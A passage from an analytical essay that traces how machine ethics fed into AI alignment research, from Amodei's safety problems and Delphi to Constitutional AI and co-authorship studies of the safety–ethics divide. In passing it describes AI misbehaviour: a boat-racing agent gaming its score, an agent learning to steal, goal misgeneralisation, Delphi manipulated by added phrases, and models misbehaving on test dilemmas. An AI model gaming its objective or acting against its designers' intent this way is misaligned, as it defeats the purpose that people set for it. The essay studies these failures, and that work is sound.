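Several of these problems closely resemble arguments Muehlhauser and Helm made in 2012. The robot that breaks the vase, like their genie, ignores anything it was not told about. The robot moved to a factory, like the network in the tank story, was trained in conditions that differ from those where it is used. Researchers could now test these problems in experiments.

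Avoiding side effects is hard even in the small version of the problem. A designer can subtract points for breaking a vase, but cannot list everything in an office that a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues consider a general penalty for changing the environment. If the penalty measures how far the room is from its original state, the robot will also try to stop others from changing anything. A better version compares the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always harmless, for example when the robot is already carrying a heavy box.

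In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues write that the designer really wants the robot to do its task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". That phrase covers many of the questions that machine ethicists had asked, but the paper doesn't discuss them. Its section on related work covers aircraft safety, "the futurist community", privacy and fairness, but not machine ethics. Its 170 references include work by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy and a 1994 paper on Asimov's first law, but nothing by Allen, Wallach, Moor or the Andersons.

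### What people do and what they ought to do

Arnold and colleagues, who worked on robots at Tufts University, objected that a machine that learns from behaviour will learn bad behaviour too. They describe a simulated shop in which an agent with 50 dollars finds a trinket that costs 30 and is worth 60 to it. The agent can buy the trinket, leave without it or steal it, with a penalty of 100 if it is caught. Buying is worth 30. Stealing is worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught, which is more than buying whenever that chance is below 30%. An ordinary reinforcement learner will then learn to steal, and a machine that infers its values by watching that learner will learn to steal too.

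Better role models would not solve every problem, because many norms depend on what happened earlier. For example, a robot should return a borrowed book but may keep one it was given, though the two situations can look identical. Arnold and colleagues construct a case in which an agent keeps returning to the same state and must alternate between two actions there, depending on where it came from. A reward function defined on states and actions can always be maximised by an agent that takes the same action every time it reaches that state, and such an agent breaks a norm half the time.

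The designer could include the agent's history in the description of each state, but covering every conceivable norm would require the whole history. No state would then ever recur, and the machine could not generalise from one state to another. The description must therefore include only the morally relevant parts of the history, and inverse reinforcement learning does not select them.

Arnold and colleagues also argue that a machine needs reasons. One person may respond to a patient in pain by calling a nurse and another by holding the patient's hand. Both follow the same norm, but a machine that only tracks behaviour cannot explain this or correct itself when somebody objects. They recommend a hybrid in which norms written in logic limit what a reinforcement learner may do. In their small demonstration, an agent on a nine-square grid heads for a permitted goal and avoids a forbidden one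 that is easier to reach.

This is sensible for a shop robot, but it would not have satisfied Muehlhauser and Helm, who thought that a superoptimizer would treat any rule outside its goals as an obstacle. Arnold and colleagues do not require people to write every norm by hand, however, because a machine could learn norms from spoken instruction or infer them from behavior. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz later tested norm inference against inverse reinforcement learning in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*.

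Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, thought that bad examples were not the only problem with learning values from observation. "Values" can mean what people value or what is right, and observation reveals only what people value. Inferring that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest would be a version of the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of deriving an "ought" from an "is". A designer could avoid the fallacy by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values people display, but that premise is hard to defend because people regularly cheat and whole societies have practised slavery.

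One of their examples is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It might have learned to jostle if it had been trained on a crowded New York street. It learned polite behavior because its designers chose polite pedestrians for it to watch, an ethical judgment they made before any learning began. Microsoft's chatbot Tay instead learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, and was soon repeating racist abuse.

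Kim and colleagues direct the same criticism at machine ethicists. Allen, Smit and Wallach had suggested letting moral behaviour evolve in a simulation, but a norm isn't valid just because it evolved. The Andersons relied on the intuitions of ethicists, who notoriously disagree. Even the hybrid that Arnold and colleagues proposed leaves open what the machine learns within its constraints.

In their own proposal, an ethical principle sets a condition, and observation shows whether an action meets it. For example, someone might steal a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. The principle requires that he could still get away with it if everybody with those reasons stole. Shop owners can say how they would respond to widespread theft, and since they would presumably install better security, the theft fails the test. But the principles, which are broadly Kantian with a utilitarian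 one added, still need a justification that people will accept. This was the first obstacle Allen, Varner and Zinser had identified in 2000.

### Gabriel's two-part problem

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, brought this dispute into alignment research. His paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) divides the problem into the technical question of how to get values into a machine reliably and the normative question of which values to put there. He quotes Allen, Smit and Wallach on why the task matters.

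Gabriel doubts that researchers can solve the technical part of alignment first and load in whatever values they like later, as some had assumed. His reason is that the method may favour some moral theories over others. A reinforcement learner maximises a total, as a utilitarian does. Rights, however, forbid doing certain things to a person no matter how much others would benefit, and it may be difficult to guarantee that a machine built to maximise will respect them.

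Learning from people does not avoid the normative part either. If the machine imitates a moral expert, someone has to pick the expert. If it learns from everyone's behaviour, someone has to decide whether "everyone" includes sociopaths and fanatics. Gabriel concludes that large amounts of human data cannot settle the question by themselves, since the people who produced the data could be mistaken.

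He also distinguishes several possible meanings of alignment. A machine could follow a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values, and these can differ. For example, an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game did what its designers had specified but not what they had intended when it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

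Gabriel wants researchers to look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for the true moral theory. Yudkowsky had also looked for agreement, but among the wishes people would have if they were better informed. Gabriel looks for it among people as they are, which makes the task also political.

### Moral judgment from text

I. J. Good, the statistician who first described an intelligence explosion, had proposed a different source of values in 1982. He imagined giving a machine discussions of ethics and many examples of behaviour "that other people called ethical", from which it would formulate one or more consistent general theories, detailed enough to apply to most realistic situations. Muehlhauser and Helm quote him in a footnote to a paragraph that rejects such learning as unsafe.

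Language models made something like Good's machine possible. They learn to predict text, and their training text contains many discussions of ethics. It also contains plenty of cruelty, with no reliable labels to tell the two apart. Good's machine would have formed a consistent theory of ethics, but nothing in this training requires a language model to do so. After this training alone, a model can continue text written from any of the moral viewpoints in its training data.

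In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the ETHICS dataset to measure how much such models had learned about ethics. It contains more than 130,000 short scenarios about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and common-sense morality. They drew on several ethical theories because they thought reducing machine ethics to one would be arbitrary. The dataset is large enough to test a model's existing knowledge but deliberately too small to teach it ethics from scratch.

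For justice, duty and virtue, a model earned credit only if it judged every scenario in a group of similar ones correctly, which reduced the benefit of lucky guesses. The best model in the original paper, after some training on the task, averaged about 71% on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder one. GPT-3, given a few examples, averaged about 39% and 32%. These scores are for 2020 models and are weak evidence of how current ones would perform. Other researchers have extended the method, and *JETHICS* (2025) covers the same five areas in Japanese with about 78,000 examples.

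In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a more ambitious system that returned a moral judgment when a user typed in an action. It judged that helping a friend is good and that helping a friend spread fake news is not. Jiang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgments from several collections, including part of ETHICS. In their first report, people who checked its answers agreed with 92.1% of them, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3 when it was given no examples.

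Users of Delphi's public website soon found that adding a phrase like "if it makes everybody happy" could make it approve of something terrible that it had condemned. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that a summary of crowd workers' opinions isn't ethics, and that Delphi gave verdicts without reasoning that a person could examine or hold somebody accountable for. They wanted machine ethics to concentrate on present and near-future uses of technology, with more transparency and democratic control.

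In a revised paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2022), Jiang and colleagues stressed that Delphi was an experiment in describing people's moral judgments. They conceded that it was biased and inconsistent, but pointed out that AI systems were already making decisions with moral consequences, and that models without such training judged worse. This is a fair answer to the charge that Delphi claimed moral authority. It is less convincing about how people would use Delphi, because a user who asks a question and reads "it's wrong" has received a verdict, even if the researchers intended only a description.

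### Written principles return

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic combined learning with stated rules in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their "constitution" listed principles in ordinary English, sixteen for each of two training stages.

In the first stage, the model answers a request designed to provoke a harmful reply, criticises its answer using a principle drawn at random from the list, and rewrites it. The researchers repeat this several times for each of about 183,000 such requests, then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. These choices replace human judgments about harm in the usual feedback method, but people still judge helpfulness.

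Bai and colleagues reported that raters found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human feedback alone, at a similar level of helpfulness. They also found that it was more likely to explain why it refused a request, but that it became preachy when trained for too long. They admitted that their choice of principles was fairly ad hoc, so they had not tried to answer Gabriel's normative question.

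In effect, this was the hybrid of top-down and bottom-up methods that Wallach and Allen had recommended in 2009. It differed greatly from MedEthEx because Bai and colleagues could write "harmful" and leave the model to apply the word as people generally do, whereas the Andersons had to turn each duty into a number before their program could use it.

### Which of the 2012 objections survived?

Muehlhauser and Helm's claim about literalness has held up least well. They expected a powerful machine to lack common sense, but language models acquired a good deal of it from text. A model asked how to make a friend happy suggests a visit or a letter without first being given a definition of happiness.

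But a machine can understand what people mean and still do something else, so the deeper part of their argument stands. Their objection that a machine may generalise wrongly from its training has held up especially well. Ji and colleagues call one form of this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Unlike the tank story, this failure has been documented in an experiment. An agent learned to play a game in which it had to collect a coin at the end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran to the end of the level anyway.

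Recent results from Anthropic are mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in several ways and tested them on fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave. Training a model on examples resembling the test improved its behaviour on the test but not in separate audits, much as Muehlhauser and Helm would have predicted. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misbehaviour on the test. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

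Skill at moral judgment also does not guarantee good conduct, as Yampolskiy and Fox had pointed out when they criticised the moral Turing test. Scores on ETHICS and approval of Delphi's answers measure how well a model predicts people's moral judgments, not whether it would act on them while carrying out some other task.

### Machine ethics as a branch of alignment

Ji and colleagues treat machine ethics as part of alignment. They name four objectives for an aligned system: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality, which means keeping to human norms and values. In their account, most alignment research deals with human preferences of every kind, including morally neutral ones like wanting a task done, while machine ethics deals specifically with moral values. They trace machine ethics from the Andersons' early programs and the deontic logic of Arkoudas, Bringsjord and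 Bello to the ETHICS dataset and language models. They also describe a formal branch that uses logic, reinforcement learning and game theory.

The survey's inclusion of machine ethics shows how its authors organise the subject, but it doesn't show that researchers in the two fields worked together. Still, it is a change from seven years earlier, when Amodei and colleagues left machine ethics out of their review. McKinlay and colleagues also describe value alignment as closely related to machine ethics, and found that the papers they reviewed often cited Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*. However, they had searched for work on human values and ethics, so their sample probably favours authors who would know the book.

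Machine ethicists also adopted the methods of alignment researchers. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, Dargasz (2025) describes an artificial moral agent that learns to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. At first it may ignore somebody drowning in the river. A "moral judge", which in practice could be a group of stakeholders, tells the agent that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds a rule to that effect. If rescuing one person would mean pushing another off the bridge, the agent also learns from the judge's feedback which duty comes first.

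## Brian Christian's case for one project, and the measured gap between safety and ethics research

While machine ethics was finding a place in alignment research, the writer Brian Christian argued that safety researchers also shared a project with AI ethics researchers, who study whether programs in use treat people fairly. In *The Alignment Problem*, Christian (2020) groups biased résumé screening with the possible existential dangers of advanced AI. In both cases, a system fails to do what the people who trained it want or expect.

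Christian explained how he came to this view in a podcast interview, *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). When he began working on the book full-time in 2016, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had warned about long-term risks, and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* had warned about algorithms already in use. That summer, Amodei and colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts which criminal defendants will reoffend. Christian thought the safety and ethics communities increasingly shared a research agenda.

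Christian argues that a parole formula with six parameters and a language model with 100 billion both raise the question of how to make a machine learning system do what people want. He interviewed about a hundred people for the book, and recalled that about half of those he talked to agreed with him and half disagreed. Dario Amodei agreed early on and thought the problems were closely related even at a technical level. By 2021, Christian believed that more people had moved towards his view than away from it.

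These are one author's impressions. Christian also had little interest in interviewing people who thought general AI was impossible or a century away, so his interviewees may have been more receptive to the idea than researchers in general.

### From parole to superintelligence

The first part of the book covers harms from existing systems. The second follows the history of reinforcement learning and its links with psychology and neuroscience, and the third deals with how machines might learn what people want. Christian put the familiar cases first so that a reader who sees that a program can send someone to jail because it learned from the wrong data can imagine a more powerful system failing in a similar way.

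One of the best cases for Christian's thesis is a story about pneumonia, which an Alignment Forum summary of *The Alignment Problem* quotes at length. Researchers were training models to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk, so that doctors could treat them outside hospital. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were low-risk. This was true in the data, but only because doctors considered asthma so dangerous that they admitted these patients immediately, probably to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The computer scientist Rich Caruana realised that his neural network must have learned the same pattern, where nobody could see it.

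Researchers in both fields would recognise this failure. The model did well on its data but would have been dangerous in use, much like the systems Amodei and colleagues worried about. It would also have harmed a particular group of patients, who could not have known why.

COMPAS fits the thesis less well. The controversy over it led to proofs that some reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 12 reoffend. Its flags are right 60% of the time in both groups, and it catches 60% of the reoffenders in both. But it wrongly flags 40% of the people in the first group who will not reoffend (20 of 50), and 10% in the second (8 of 80). When the groups reoffend at different rates, and some flags are right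 and others wrong, no program can equalise all three measures.

An engineer can't solve this by making the program do what people want, because people want conflicting things. Somebody has to decide which measure matters most. Christian knew his account left this out. He had planned a tenth chapter and was very interested in how a machine should combine people's differing preferences, but the book was already about eighteen months late.

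Christian also stretched the idea of alignment to cover climate change and inequality, arguing that societies had maximised measures like quarterly profit and neglected whatever those measures left out. Robert Wiblin, who was interviewing him, replied that people have long known that maximising profit damages the climate, but have failed to stop it because some groups benefit. Christian accepted the point. Wiblin's point also applies to some unfair algorithms, since a company may know that its program discriminates and keep using it because it is profitable.

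### Which ethics Christian meant

Christian joins safety to AI ethics, which he calls the "fairness/accountability/transparency agenda" in the interview. His examples are parole, hiring and medical diagnosis. He comes closest to machine ethics in the last part of the book, which covers moral uncertainty and a dispute between possibilists and actualists. Possibilists think people should take the first step of the best plan open to them, while actualists think they should first consider whether they would carry the plan through. How a machine should advise a procrastinator depends on how this dispute is resolved.

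Christian was closer to the safety side when he wrote the book. He was affiliated with CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley, and CHAI's *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020) presents the book as a chronicle of technical AI safety.

He did not explain why others disagreed with him, but *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a common complaint from each side. Some AI ethics researchers think that speculation about future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Some engineers think that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague to build into software. The second complaint is weak in the case of COMPAS, where the definitions of fairness are precise but conflict with each other.

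The first complaint became very public in 2023, after more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause. Roytburg and Miller treat support for the pause as common ground between the fields. But several AI ethics researchers criticised the letter for dwelling on speculative risks and ignoring existing harms.

### Who writes papers together

To measure how often researchers in the two fields collaborate, Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

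A paper counts as pure safety if all its matching keywords come from the safety list, and as pure ethics if they all come from the ethics list. The collection has 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. Roytburg and Miller label authors by combining the scores of their papers, so someone with one pure safety paper and one pure ethics paper is a mixed author. They then link co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

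Roytburg and Miller report a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that 83.1% of co-author links join members of the same field. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay within safety and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within ethics. These figures imply that for every 100 links between the fields there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, join members of the same field. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the links would have done so.

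This calculation uses two groups, but the network has three. Of its 4,564 authors, 2,328 (51%) are mixed. Roytburg and Miller don't explain whether they left these authors out or assigned each to one side. If they left them out, the 83.1% describes only the less mixed half of the network.

The 51% could be weak evidence against a deep divide. It suggests that most researchers with at least two papers have done some work in both fields, but the keywords are too crude to support this with much confidence. The safety list contains "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list contains "transparency", so an ordinary fairness paper that mentions validation could count as mixed.

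Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, and they repeat this in the abstract of the published version (Roytburg and Miller, 2026). The matching result in the paper itself is about authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers.

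This apparent fragility is mostly a feature of the whole network, in which a few prolific people connect almost everybody, whatever they work on. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the best-connected 5% still lay on 86.4% of the shortest chains between the two groups.

Their results on distance are more informative. A chain of at most five co-authorships links 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were random, so the fields are further apart than chance would predict. The figure is 23.6% for pairs within safety but only 15.0% for pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly harder to connect with one another than with safety researchers.

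These results are based on co-authorship, which Roytburg and Miller chose because it shows direct collaboration and citations are a noisy sign of influence. Co-authorship cannot show who reads whom. Gabriel's 2020 paper on values and alignment, for example, has a single author and would add no links. The study also excludes journals, where machine ethicists published much of their work, and preprints, which safety researchers use heavily.

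### Who discusses the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's field. Their collection of 3,555 papers runs to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

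Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. Engagement is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the two fields' ideas together. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not available online.

| | Low integration | High integration |
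|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 3,373 papers (95.4%) | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

The 95.4% figure calls for caution because a low score can't show a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, which is how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement. A paper on facial recognition may leave out superintelligence simply because it is irrelevant to the subject. The disengaged group also includes papers that cite the other field in passing. About 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers refer to the other field, though usually briefly.

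To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is not very good. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures are not an independent check of the model's scores.

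They checked only 100 of the papers that the model had classified as disengaged. If the model had missed real engagement or integration in 3% of that group, about a hundred more papers would belong in the other three groups. More than nine papers in ten would still be disengaged, so the main finding is fairly reliable, but comparisons among the three small groups are less so.

With that caution, researchers in the two fields seem to differ in how they approach the other field. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 are from AI ethics. One argument in them is that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works, when deployed systems often don't. Safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers.

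Contact between the fields centres on value alignment. About 31% each of the bridging and confrontational papers cover moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. Reward modelling, a step in learning from human feedback, appears in 25% of bridging papers, 38% of confrontational papers and 10% of disengaged papers. None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers covers robustness to attack, but 20% of the disengaged papers do.

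Bridging papers typically apply a safety method, such as reward modelling or training on a written constitution, to the question of whose values a system should have. Confrontational papers ask whether anyone can combine values that people disagree about into a single target. Gabriel raised much the same issue in 2020. The two fields therefore overlap and conflict on a subject that machine ethicists had been working on since 2000.

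Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not go as far as Christian. They want researchers to work together on shared problems, such as safeguards that interfere with one another (methods that reduce toxic language, for instance, can bias a model against marginalised groups). But they doubt that the two communities could, or even should, merge, since separate groups can pursue independent lines of inquiry.

### Machine ethics within the counts

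Neither study isolates machine ethics. Roytburg and Miller have "machine ethics" on their ethics list and "human feedback" on their safety list, so a paper that uses human feedback to teach a model moral judgment could count as ethics, safety or mixed, depending on its wording. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sort papers mainly by where they appeared, so they count machine ethics papers at AIES as AI ethics. Kim and colleagues cite two such papers from 2018, one on a computational model of moral decision-making and one on a deontological approach to machine ethics.

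Citations would be a more direct sign of whether alignment researchers drew on machine ethics, but neither study counts them. Among a few examples, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) cites none of the leading machine ethicists, while Kim and colleagues (2019), Gabriel (2020) and Ji and colleagues (2023) each cite at least one. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2015 statement of research priorities for safe and beneficial AI, so they draw on both literatures.

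These four papers are not a representative sample and don't establish a trend. The one that leaves out machine ethics is about accidents, while the other three deal directly with moral values, so the difference may be due more to subject than to date.

To count citations properly, one would first have to decide where machine ethics ends and alignment begins. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, treats "machine ethics" and "value alignment" as interchangeable search terms, and its search of seven databases returned 605 results. McKinlay and colleagues distinguish the two, contrasting their account of alignment as a process with an earlier review of machine ethics by Tolmeijer and colleagues, which sorts systems partly by the ethical theory they use.

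Dargasz writes that research on ethical reinforcement learning agents has also diverged somewhat from traditional machine ethics. If a paper on such agents cites the Andersons, one reviewer could count the citation as a link between two fields, while another could count it as a reference to earlier work in the same field.
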